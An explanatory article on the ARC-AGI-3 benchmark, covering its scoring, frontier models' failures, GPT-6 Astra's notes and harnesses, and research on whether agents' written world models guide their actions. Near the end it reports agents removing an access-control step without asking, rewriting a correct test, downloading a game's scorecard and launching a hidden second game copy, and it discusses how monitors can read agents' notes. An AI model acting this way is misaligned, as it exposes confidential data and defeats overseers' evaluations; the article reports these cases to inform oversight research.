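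The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private, for testing models that companies serve over the internet, and 55 are fully private, for ARC Prize's own competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter.

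The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on the number of actions a player takes and not just on whether it wins. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the median as the baseline *h*. An agent that completes the level in *a* actions scores

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 25 scores (20/25)², or 64%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. An agent that takes 10 reaches the cap, which is 132% under the formula, although the paper elsewhere gives 115% as the maximum for a level. ARC Prize ends the run after 100 actions, five times the baseline.

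Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1 to 5, and the score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that finishes the first three levels at the human pace therefore gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all games.

Because of the squaring, an agent that explores by trying everything scores close to zero, so a high score is good evidence that the agent can predict what its actions will do. But even a score of 100% doesn't mean the agent matched people on every level. An agent that took twice as many actions as the baseline on the first of five levels would get 25% there. If it got 115% on each of the other four, its weighted average would be (0.25 + 14 × 1.15)/15, or 109%, which the cap would reduce to 100%.

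### Three ways to misunderstand a game

At the launch in March 2026, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. If every game had five levels, an agent could score 0.5% by completing the first level of four of the 55 games at the human pace and no other levels.

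The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Opus 4.7 (0.18%), also scored below 1%. To find out why, ARC Prize examined 160 of their replays on the public games and the models' stated reasoning. Its researchers wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common failures.

The most frequent failure was noticing what an action does without working out what it is for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By its fourth move, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turns the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key apply the paint. Both were correct pieces of the transition rule, but it never combined them into a plan to turn the container to match the target and then dip it, and it scored 0%.

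Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combinations of keys, as the arcade game Breakout, and wasted its moves testing ideas from Breakout. In other replays, models referred to Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. ARC Prize accepts the use of analogies, since some prior knowledge helps, but these models turned a superficial likeness into a complete theory of the game.

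Finally, a model could finish a level with the wrong theory. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions with the theory that a click teleported the active character, which worked because the level was simple. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus's theory was now that clicking on each target would fill it, and it never recovered. The faulty corridor function failed in the same way.

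The two models had different weaknesses. Opus settled quickly on a theory, often a wrong one, which ARC Prize calls "wrong compression". GPT-5.5 considered more theories but committed to none, which ARC Prize calls "failure to compress". In ar25, where objects move as mirror images, GPT-5.5 correctly described the mirror effect but then kept suggesting that the game might be Tetris, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. The comparison is a little uncertain because GPT-5.5's reasoning was not visible in the normal test, and ARC Prize had to use a special mode to elicit it.

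By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. That month, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, described a harness called Schema, which has a model write each game as a program, test the program against the moves so far and use it to plan. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% without Schema and 95% with it. A combination of two Anthropic models scored 99% with Schema. The scores with Schema are somewhat inflated, because when a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues replayed it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Anyone can also study the public games in advance. Still, the models available in July could evidently write good world models of these games when a harness required it.

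### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

On 3 September 2026, the day of Astra's release, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model receives all the information it needs to solve the game, but it has to decide what to keep in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for managing context. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

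The table gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run, to the nearest thousand dollars, at six settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
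| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The amount of reasoning hardly affected performance with the Provider Adapter. It had a large effect with the Standard harness, though the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with hidden reasoning turned off reasons in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps, while hidden reasoning is lost after every move. The high cost of the run without hidden reasoning is consistent with the model writing a lot, but ARC Prize doesn't explain the result. Across the public and semi-private games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

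At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it could complete the games. People are still far more cost-efficient. The best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

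An agent that needs half as many actions as a typical person must be predicting the results of its actions rather than exploring at random. The number of actions doesn't show whether it makes those predictions in its notes, its hidden reasoning or its activations.

### Reading Astra's shorthand

ARC Prize reproduced four of the notes that Astra kept as it played. Three come from s5i5, a game with coloured mechanisms that change length and a hub that turns. The fourth comes from another game, wa30.

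| Note | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` | This is level 8. The hub is in rotation position 2, with the colour-8 mechanism apparently pointing down. The colour-14 mechanism has length 1. |
| `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | Click at (39, 4) to shorten mechanism 9, at (49, 18) to rotate, and at (59, 11) to lengthen mechanism 14. |
| `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | Lengthen mechanism 8 to 3, then shorten mechanism 10 to 2, then shorten mechanism 8 to 1. |
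| `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` | On turn 5 the player is at (24, 20), carrying nothing and facing west. |

The first and last notes describe states, the second lists controls and the third is a plan. They are precise enough to translate almost directly into Python:

```python
state = {"level": 8, "hub": 2, "length": {14: 1}}

controls = {
    ("shorten", 9): (39, 4),
    ("rotate",): (49, 18),
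    ("lengthen", 14): (59, 11),
}

plan = [("set_length", 8, 3),
        ("set_length", 10, 2),
        ("set_length", 8, 1)]
```

The notes have most of the features that the first section used to define a symbolic representation. Their parts are discrete, since a mechanism has length 1 or 2 and the player is at one pair of coordinates. Anyone can read them and correct a wrong length without changing anything else. They also show variable binding. In `extend8 to3`, 8 fills the role of the mechanism that changes and 3 the role of its new length. The next step puts 10 and 2 in the same roles, so Astra didn't need a separate instruction for each mechanism or length.

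These notes mostly lack transition rules. The corridor's rules had preconditions, such as holding the key. The list of controls gives the effect of a click but not when the click will fail, how far a mechanism can extend or what might block it. ARC Prize reports that Astra represented the games' mechanics as logical rules, but none of the four notes is an if-then rule.

Yet the plan seems to depend on information that isn't in these notes. It lengthens mechanism 8 and shortens it again two steps later, which would be pointless unless the step in between required mechanism 8 to be long or the lengthening had moved something. Astra seems to have predicted several states ahead and written down only the resulting plan. If so, its written world model contained the state, but much of the transition rule remained in the network, and nobody has looked for it there.

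ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense. The notes matter most in the Standard harness, where a model has to keep its own record of the game. Astra scored best with the Provider Adapter, which also lets it rely on earlier reasoning that nobody outside OpenAI can read. The least of its world model is therefore visible in that setup.

### Four programs for a maze

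ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness from one of its early testing partners. PRO-LONG adds a sandbox where the model can run its own code, and there the transition rules became visible as well. Astra wrote tools for each game, including parsers that turned the grid into objects, models of the game's state, search algorithms and planners. For longer games, the tools grew into small software libraries.

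In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote `maze_solver.py` for navigation. It then added combat rules in `combat_solver.py` and patrol movements in `patrol_solver.py`. A fourth program, `sync_state.py`, compared predictions with what happened in the game.

This is an executable world model, and Astra built it up in parts as the game revealed new mechanics. The fourth program checks predictions against observations, as the line `if observed != predicted` does in the previous section's loop. People designed that loop in WorldCoder and Schema, but Astra wrote its own check in tu93. Opus 4.7 had no such check when it carried a false theory of clicking from the first level of ka59 into the second.

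ARC Prize presents tu93 as an example and gives no score for Astra in PRO-LONG, so it is hard to say how good the programs were or how often Astra wrote such a check. It also warns that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. PRO-LONG results reflect the model and its tools together, so they can't be compared with the human baseline.

### Later models

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November. ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and its rivals in both harnesses.

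| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Models from other companies show results similar to Astra's. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the same large gap between harnesses, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the Standard harness, where a model depends most on what it chooses to write down. ARC Prize has closely analyzed only Astra's notation, so it isn't clear whether the other models succeed in the same way. Fable 5.2's notes would make a good comparison.

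The competition accepts only open-source systems that run offline, so entrants can't call a company's model. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%. It had also won a preview competition in the summer of 2025, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. Its system in the preview used a small neural network to learn which actions would change the picture and then tried those actions, which is closer to guided search than to modelling a game. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones.

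Alexis Fox and co-authors won the prize for research papers with a system that gives a model the complete history of its observations and actions and lets it search that history with code. Help from such systems can be uneven. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness Fox had earlier worked on at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

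### Whose achievement is it?

The gap between harnesses led to the first sceptical replies. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that many reports, including one by her own publication, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The two scores aren't comparable because Astra's came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. She also noted that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

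Constantin is right about the comparison, but her headline goes too far. ARC Prize says the Provider Adapter manages the model's memory and contains no advice about the games, so any knowledge of a game's rules had to come from Astra itself. Better memory alone also doesn't produce scores as high as Astra's. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retained reasoning and compaction tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July. Tripling Sol's public score of 13.3% would raise it only to about 40%. Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol in the Standard harness, where the comparison is fair.

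Marcus published *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on the day of the release and marked it as very tentative. He wrote that it was "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly creates and manipulates symbolic world models. He added that nobody knew how robust the ability was, and called this "THE key question". He expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, and suspected that Astra would do best where answers can be checked. He was also disappointed that OpenAI had revealed so little about how the system works.

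Astra supports part of what Marcus has argued. A leading model used discrete states and bound variables when it had to learn something new, as one would expect if the representation claim is true. This doesn't yet show that it needed them. Showing that would take experiments that remove or alter the written model. The programs for tu93 fit the tool claim, but a single example without a score is weak support. The architecture claim fits the evidence less well. In 2025 Marcus wrote that language models "never induce" a proper model of a chessboard, but Astra appears to have induced usable models of dozens of games much less familiar than chess.

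Defenders of the architecture claim can reasonably reply that OpenAI has not disclosed what happens between a request and Astra's answer. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a model may be using its own tools behind the company's interface, even though the official test provides none. If Astra has symbolic machinery there, its success is not evidence that training alone is enough. The secrecy Marcus complains about therefore makes it hard to use Astra's success as evidence for either his case or OpenAI's.

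ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 to test whether AI could efficiently form causal world models and reach goals without instructions, and it concluded that Astra "clears this bar". It called the result a step change but did not regard it as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are small, with deterministic rules and fixed goals, so an agent never faces an action that works only some of the time, as with the sticking lock, or a goal that changes halfway. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and closed the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era", as quoted in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026).

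François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, reviewed its post on Astra before publication. The foundation's more pessimistic paper from April argued that models of this kind can reason well only in domains that their training covers thoroughly and where they get exact feedback on their answers, whereas human reasoning has no such limit. Astra's success with unfamiliar games counts against that view, unless its training included a great many similar games. Any test of robustness has to address that possibility. Some evidence suggests that Astra's advantage was specific to this sort of task. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Astra came third on a general index of model ability at its release, five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

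## Do the written models do the work?

An agent's notes can be correct without affecting what it does. When GPT-6 Astra writes that the player is at (24, 20), carrying nothing and facing west, its next move may depend on that line. Or the network may compute the move in its activations, from the picture and its hidden reasoning, and write the line as a by-product. The notes and the score could look the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to change what an agent writes or keeps and see whether its play changes.

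### An agent that has to write a program

Rodionov's first agent, from May 2026 and described earlier, wrote a Python model of each game and kept simplifying it. It consisted of OpenAI's coding agent Codex and a script that sent Codex prompts. Codex started each game with empty templates for a transition rule, a planner, and code to convert between pictures and states. Rodionov wanted Codex to run a verifier after every change to its code, to list any recorded pictures that the program got wrong. A separate tool, the plan executor, carried out a plan in the real game one action at a time and stopped as soon as the picture differed from the prediction.

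The agent played each of the 25 public games once. With GPT-5.5 it solved 15 and scored 58.1%, and with GPT-5.4 it solved 8 and scored 41.3%. Results for single games were erratic. On ft09, the weaker GPT-5.4 scored 100% and GPT-5.5 only 57.8%. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes committed to a wrong model early and then kept refining it instead of considering alternatives.

An agent can evidently play well with a program of this kind. But this agent always had the program, the simplification and the verifier together, so its score can't show what each contributed.

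### Removing the program

Two months later, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four simpler agents. The textual agent had to describe the game in a text file. The executable agent also had to maintain code for the game's rules and for planning, in any form it chose. The simplification agent did the same and received regular prompts to replace special cases with shared rules. The verification agent had all of this plus fixed templates, the verifier and a requirement to reproduce every recorded picture exactly. Each agent played the 25 public games once with each model and reasoning effort.

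| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

A better model or more reasoning raised every agent's score, often by more than any change in how the agent had to represent the game. Requiring the agent only to maintain a program lowered the score in three of the four rows, including both rows for GPT-5.5. Rodionov thinks this diverted effort from playing. Also requiring simplification raised the score in every row except the weakest model's, where repeated rewriting may have damaged programs that were only partly correct.

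The verification agent scored highest in all four rows, by 0.6 to 6.8 points, but used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the textual agent. Some of these margins are smaller than the effect of one unlucky game. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verification agent scored under 5% on a game where the simplification agent scored 100%. That difference moves a 25-game average by almost four points, and the two agents' averages were only 1.7 points apart. Still, the verification agent's advantage is probably real, though its size is uncertain. If all four agents were equally good, it would have only a 1 in 256 chance of leading in all four rows.

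Rodionov then tested updated versions of the textual and verification agents with GPT-5.6 Sol. At extra high effort, the verification agent completed all 183 levels and scored 99.0%, while the textual agent missed five levels and scored 92.3%. At maximum effort, both completed every level, with the verification agent scoring 98.8% and the textual agent 96.0%. The textual agent needed 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the human baseline of 17,135. The verification agent needed 7,758 actions but used 3.4 times as many tokens as the textual agent.

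Rodionov therefore answers no to the question in his title, at least for Sol at maximum effort on the public games. Such a model doesn't have to be forced to maintain a program. It may still use programs, because the textual agent could run Python. It could write a short script to test a plan and find the script again later, because each game was normally one long conversation. The study also can't show whether the text file had any effect, since all four agents had to keep one. OpenAI released both GPT-5.5 and Sol after the games became public, so either model may have seen them in training.

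### Programs, logs and general memory

Other ARC-AGI-3 harnesses differ in how strictly they require an explicit model. Their developers ran the tests described here themselves, on the public games.

Schema, described earlier, requires a program that fits the recorded moves, and it cancels any queued actions when a prediction fails. *Workspace Optimization* (Sarafian, Kaplun and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamTeam, which divides the job among six roles. One role interprets the picture, for example, and another maintains the transition rule. When a prediction fails, the role responsible for it makes a repair, and the harness replays earlier moves to check whether the repair broke anything that used to work. DreamTeam averaged 38.4% over two runs in spring 2026, against 36% for the best comparable earlier system, and used 31% fewer actions per game.

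PRO-LONG, the harness in which Astra wrote its four programs for a maze, requires no world model. It appends every observation and action to a log, which the agent searches with standard text commands and Python (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026). AVO, a general agent that NVIDIA first used to speed up code for its graphics processors, has a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects it when it gets stuck, but no dedicated layer for world models.

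*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) lets the agent decide whether to use a model. In its best version, the playing agent can ask a second agent to build or repair a Python model, and can ignore the result.

| Harness | Explicit world model | Language model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Program required | Opus 4.8, then Fable 5 on weak games | 99.0%, keeping the better run |
| Rodionov, verification | Program required | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% |
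| Rodionov, textual | Text required | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.0% |
| PRO-LONG | Not required | Fable 5 | 94.6% |
| Tycho | Program optional | Opus 5 | 100% |
| AVO | Not required | Opus 5 | 100% |

Tycho and AVO, in the last two rows, both use Opus 5 and took almost the same number of actions (6,641 and 6,624). A dedicated world-model layer evidently isn't necessary for a perfect score with this language model. The comparison can't show more than that, because the systems differ in many other ways, and AVO is a coding agent that could write a model of a game if it needed one.

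Scores have more room to differ with weaker models. With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 500 actions per game, PRO-LONG scored 41.2%, while Rodionov's first agent scored 45.1% and used 5.8 times as many tokens. Under the same limit, with the better of two runs counted, PRO-LONG scored 82.1% and Schema 84.4%. Requiring a program may therefore add a few points but use many more tokens. Forcing more on a model can also hurt performance. Tufa Labs' small model won a mid-competition prize by writing and running its own Python, but it played worse with hand-made tools, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026).

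Tycho also provides evidence that a more accurate world model doesn't always lead to better play. Lehmann and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 under several policies. When the harness automatically triggered a repair after each failed check, the programs reproduced the recorded moves much more accurately than when the playing agent decided whether to request one, but the score was lower, at 83.1% against 88.5%. They ran each policy only once, so the gap may be partly luck. But a program can reproduce every movement on the screen without containing the goal of the game, and then further repairs to the movements won't help an agent win.

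### Wiping the agent's files

Fox and colleagues came closest to deleting an agent's written model. They ran GPT-5.5 with and without the log, and in some runs they wiped the agent's files, including its notes and programs, before each call to the model. Wiping the files reduced the score from 24.0% to 19.9% without the log, but only from 41.2% to 40.7% with it.

So saved notes helped somewhat when the agent had little else to go on, but almost not at all when it had a full record of the game, presumably because it could then rebuild whatever it needed. However, the wipe was incomplete. The agent could still see up to about 250,000 tokens of recent conversation, and each log entry included the agent's own summary of its plan.

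Running code seems to matter more than saving it in files. When the agent could only read and search the log, it scored 27.2%. Adding Python raised the score to 38.3%, and adding tools for writing and editing files raised it by only another 2.9 points, although Python can write files too. In m0r0, a game about steering two blocks through a maze, agents with the log wrote their own transition functions without being told to, and searched for routes of more than 50 moves. They scored 100% in all five runs, while agents without the log averaged 34.2%. The programs very likely helped there, but the log itself may account for part of the difference.

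### What the visible notes leave out

An agent can also keep its world model in reasoning that users never see. In the official ARC-AGI-3 harness of July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its hidden reasoning after every action. It could still read its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but the harness began dropping the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol no longer had to work out the game afresh on every turn. Its score on the public games rose to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens.

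Sol's visible notes must have left out much of what it needed. It is harder to say how much of the missing information was in the hidden reasoning, because compaction also preserved facts about early moves that the official harness threw away, and OpenAI published no separate score for each setting. The result also doesn't show that notes could never be enough, because OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning intact, which gives them little practice in writing everything down. Astra evidently wrote better notes than Sol, but it too scored much higher when it could keep its hidden reasoning.

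An agent also cannot recover some facts from the current picture. In tu93, the maze with the patrols, a 64-cell bar shows the share of moves remaining, rounded to the nearest cell. Lehmann and colleagues calculate that if the bar shrinks by one cell after the first move, the player may have started with anywhere from 43 to 127 moves. If a second move leaves 61 cells, the range narrows to between 43 and 51. An agent that forgets the earlier bars loses this information, however well it understands the maze.

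### Changing the reasoning text

Researchers have tested reasoning text more directly than they have tested notes. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it or replaced it with filler, and had the model answer the question. The answers changed often on some tasks and rarely on others. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their chain of thought. Those models are out of date, but researchers still use the method.

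In 2025, Kaya Stechly and colleagues corrupted the training data instead. They trained small transformers to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a search algorithm, and trained others on steps that belonged to different mazes. The second group solved about as many problems, sometimes more. A model can therefore perform well even if its intermediate text has nothing to do with the problem, so an agent's score is not a reliable way to judge its notes. The result is weaker evidence about Astra, because Astra's notes describe the game it is playing.

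Two 2026 papers deal with complications that any test of notes will face. *Project Ariadne* replaces one step in an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from that point, so the agent generates all the later steps again and has a chance to notice the error. *Breaking the Chain* examines models that produce an intermediate structure and then derive an answer from it. If somebody edits the structure to conflict with the original question, the model may treat the conflict as a mistake in the prompt and ignore the edit. When an external tool computed the answers from the structure, they followed the edits much more reliably. An agent that ignores a false note may therefore have used its notes until one of them looked wrong.

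The experiment most like an ARC-AGI-3 game took place in a grid world. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that edits to an agent's reasoning text strongly changed which action it preferred, while edits to a hidden representation had much less effect. This suggests that the text partly determined the action, but the comparison is not quite even, because the hidden representation predicted how decisive the agent would be, not where things were. In the same study, changes in whether the agent's stated beliefs were correct explained only a small fraction of its changes of action, so text can influence actions through something other than its accuracy.

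### Editing one note at a time

To run the equivalent experiment on a written world model, an experimenter would change a single entry and predict the agent's next action. Suppose the agent in the corridor now sees only its own cell and has two unlabelled buttons. It has already fetched the key from cell 1 and is back in cell 2, on its way to the door. Its notes read: "A = left, B = right. Key in hand. Key was in cell 1." The experimenter could falsify the entry about the key, swap the two buttons, or both.

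| Notes after the edit | Direction the agent should choose | Button it should press |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Right, to the door | B |
| "No key" | Left, to fetch the key | A |
| A and B exchanged | Right, to the door | A |
| Both edits | Left, to fetch the key | B |

The last row is the most informative. If edits confuse the agent, two should disrupt its play more than one. If the agent uses the notes, the second edit should cancel the first and it should press B again. An agent that doesn't use the notes to choose its move would press B in all four cases. Feng and Steinhardt's double swap of binding IDs, described earlier, worked on the same principle.

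Deleting an entry instead tests whether the agent needs it. Without the entry about the key, the agent might go back to look or try the door to find out, so there is no single action to predict. If the agent carries on as before, it has the information from another source.

The experimenter would have to close off those other sources by removing hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and by removing or altering the record of past moves, since PRO-LONG's agents did nearly as well after losing their files. The edited fact must also be absent from the current picture. In Astra's notes on s5i5, a false length for a mechanism would be a poor choice if the agent can measure the mechanism on the screen. The position of the control that shortens it might be better, because the agent learned what that control does by clicking on it. Some edits should change only the wording, to show how much an agent's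 play varies when the meaning stays the same.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment for Astra or any other frontier model playing ARC-AGI-3. A simpler version exists for agents that do office and programming work. *The Memory Trap* (2026) compares what agents do with and without a note saved from an earlier, harmless task. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 had saved a note after deleting a scratch file. In all ten runs with that note in its memory, it later removed an access-control step without asking, which opened confidential case files to every reader on the account. In another example, an agent had to deal with a faulty fraud check. With any of six notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, it rewrote a correct test, but without a note it left the test's expected values unchanged in all 12 sessions.

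These notes clearly affected what the agents did. But they carried over a way of behaving, not the state or rules of an environment, and the comparison was between having a note and not having one. An agent may follow a general instruction in its notes but get the positions of objects from somewhere else.

### What an overseer can learn from the notes

If an agent's notes determine its actions, a person can read them to see what it will do next and correct a line to prevent a wrong move. If the notes only accompany the actions, a reassuring line is no evidence about the next move. The results so far suggest something in between, where the notes affect actions in some conditions but leave out a good deal.

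Astra plays best with the Provider Adapter, where it can rely on reasoning that ARC Prize can't read. Even readable reasoning takes some care to interpret, because the agent's preference for an action in the grid world had usually settled well before its reasoning ended. A monitor that read only the conclusion might see a justification for a choice already made.

An agent can also use an accurate world model that omits what an overseer most needs to know. When Rodionov audited early runs of his agents, he found that one using GPT-5.5 had apparently downloaded a scorecard or similar material about the game it was playing. An older agent, using GPT-5.4, seemed to have started a second copy of its game, where it could try moves that didn't count. Neither action would have made a correct Python model of the game look any worse. Rodionov found the problem in the records of the agents' actions,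 discarded the results and closed the loopholes.

One way to ensure that an agent relies on its written model is to let the model choose the actions. Some systems already do this in part. sethkarten reports in *Continual Harness* that saved routines produced 62% of the system's actions across 25 games. A stricter harness could refuse any action that the agent's program had not planned and predicted. Rodionov's plan executor came close, but the agent could bypass it. If the rule were compulsory, an overseer could check the program and know that it governed every move. The rule might reduce performance, since Tycho performed best when the agent was free to ignore its model.

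## How can one tell from behaviour whether a world model is right?

When a world model is a program, anyone who knows the true rules can run it alongside them and compare the results. Nobody can do this with a latent world model, so outsiders have to judge it by the system's behaviour. Theory offers some support for this approach, because an agent that succeeds widely enough must have learned how its environment works, but most tests of success are much too narrow to show this.

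### Acting well after a change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that copes with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct model of what causes what. Suppose a lamp beside the corridor's door glows whenever the door is unlocked. An agent sees only the lamp and must bet on whether the door is unlocked. It can't work out from past observations whether the lock switches the lamp on or the lamp, through a light sensor, releases the lock. Now somebody switches the lamp on by hand and tells the agent so. The agent should bet on "unlocked" if the lamp controls the lock, but ignore the lamp if the lock controls it. An agent that keeps betting well after changes like this must have learned which one controls the other, whether or not it can state this.

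The theorem measures performance by regret, the amount by which the agent's average payoff falls short of the best possible. If regret is zero, a tester can recover the causal diagram and its probabilities exactly in almost all tasks of the right kind. If regret is small, the recovered diagram may lack weak causal links, and the errors in its probabilities are at most proportional to the regret. The tester must know the payoffs and see the agent's decisions under many different changes, including random mixtures of them. The tester recovers the diagram and probabilities by adjusting a mixture until the agent's decision flips.

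The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment and that the decision doesn't affect the environment. It can therefore apply to bets and diagnoses, but not to the corridor or ARC-AGI-3, where every action can change the state. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that affect the environment.

### Reading a probability from a choice

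Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem for agents whose actions do change the state. The agent receives goals made of up to *n* sub-goals in a fixed order, such as going to the kitchen and then starting the dishwasher. Some goals offer a choice between two such sequences. On every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If *n* is greater than 1, its choices determine an estimate *P̂* of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

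|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The environment must have a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed rules. The agent must see the whole state, and every state must be reachable from every other. The corridor fails this last condition because the agent can't put the key down, but a restart button would fix that.

To see how the recovery works, take the sticking lock described earlier, which the right key opens 80% of the time, and suppose that the door locks itself again after each try. The agent can achieve its goal by pressing a red button and then opening the door at most *r* times in ten tries, or by pressing a blue button and then opening it more than *r* times. It has to make all ten tries in either case, so it should press the button with the more likely outcome.

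| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings | Chance of more than *r* | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | Blue |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | Blue |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | Red |

The tester repeats the offer with different values of *r*. A good agent switches from blue to red at *r* = 8, so the tester estimates *P* as 8/10. The tester doesn't need to know anything about the lock or ask the agent for a number. A less competent agent's choices give a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, the agent may still press blue at *r* = 8, because 38% is more than half of 62%, so it could switch at 8 or 9.

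Longer goals allow more tries and so give a more precise estimate. For *P* = 0.8 and a perfect agent, the bound is about 0.13 with 21 sub-goals and 0.04 with 201. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 201 sub-goals, the bound is about 0.13, so even an unreliable agent must have learned a good deal if it can pursue long goals. In a deterministic world, *P* is 0 or 1 and the bound is zero. But Richens and colleagues proved that when an agent only has to get the next step right, its choices can be optimal and still reveal nothing about *P*, so it need not have learned the probabilities at all.

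The theorem requires an agent to perform evenly across all goals, which real agents don't do. Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that failed completely at some goals. The guarantee doesn't apply to such agents, but the recovered probabilities were fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. Two later papers relax the assumptions. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) certifies a world model one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on the transition being tested. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state.

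Coping with a changed environment requires more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same one. In the corridor with the lamp, an agent could plan well without knowing whether the lock controls the lamp or the lamp controls the lock, as long as the two always go together. But if somebody interfered with one of them, the agent would need to know which controls which.

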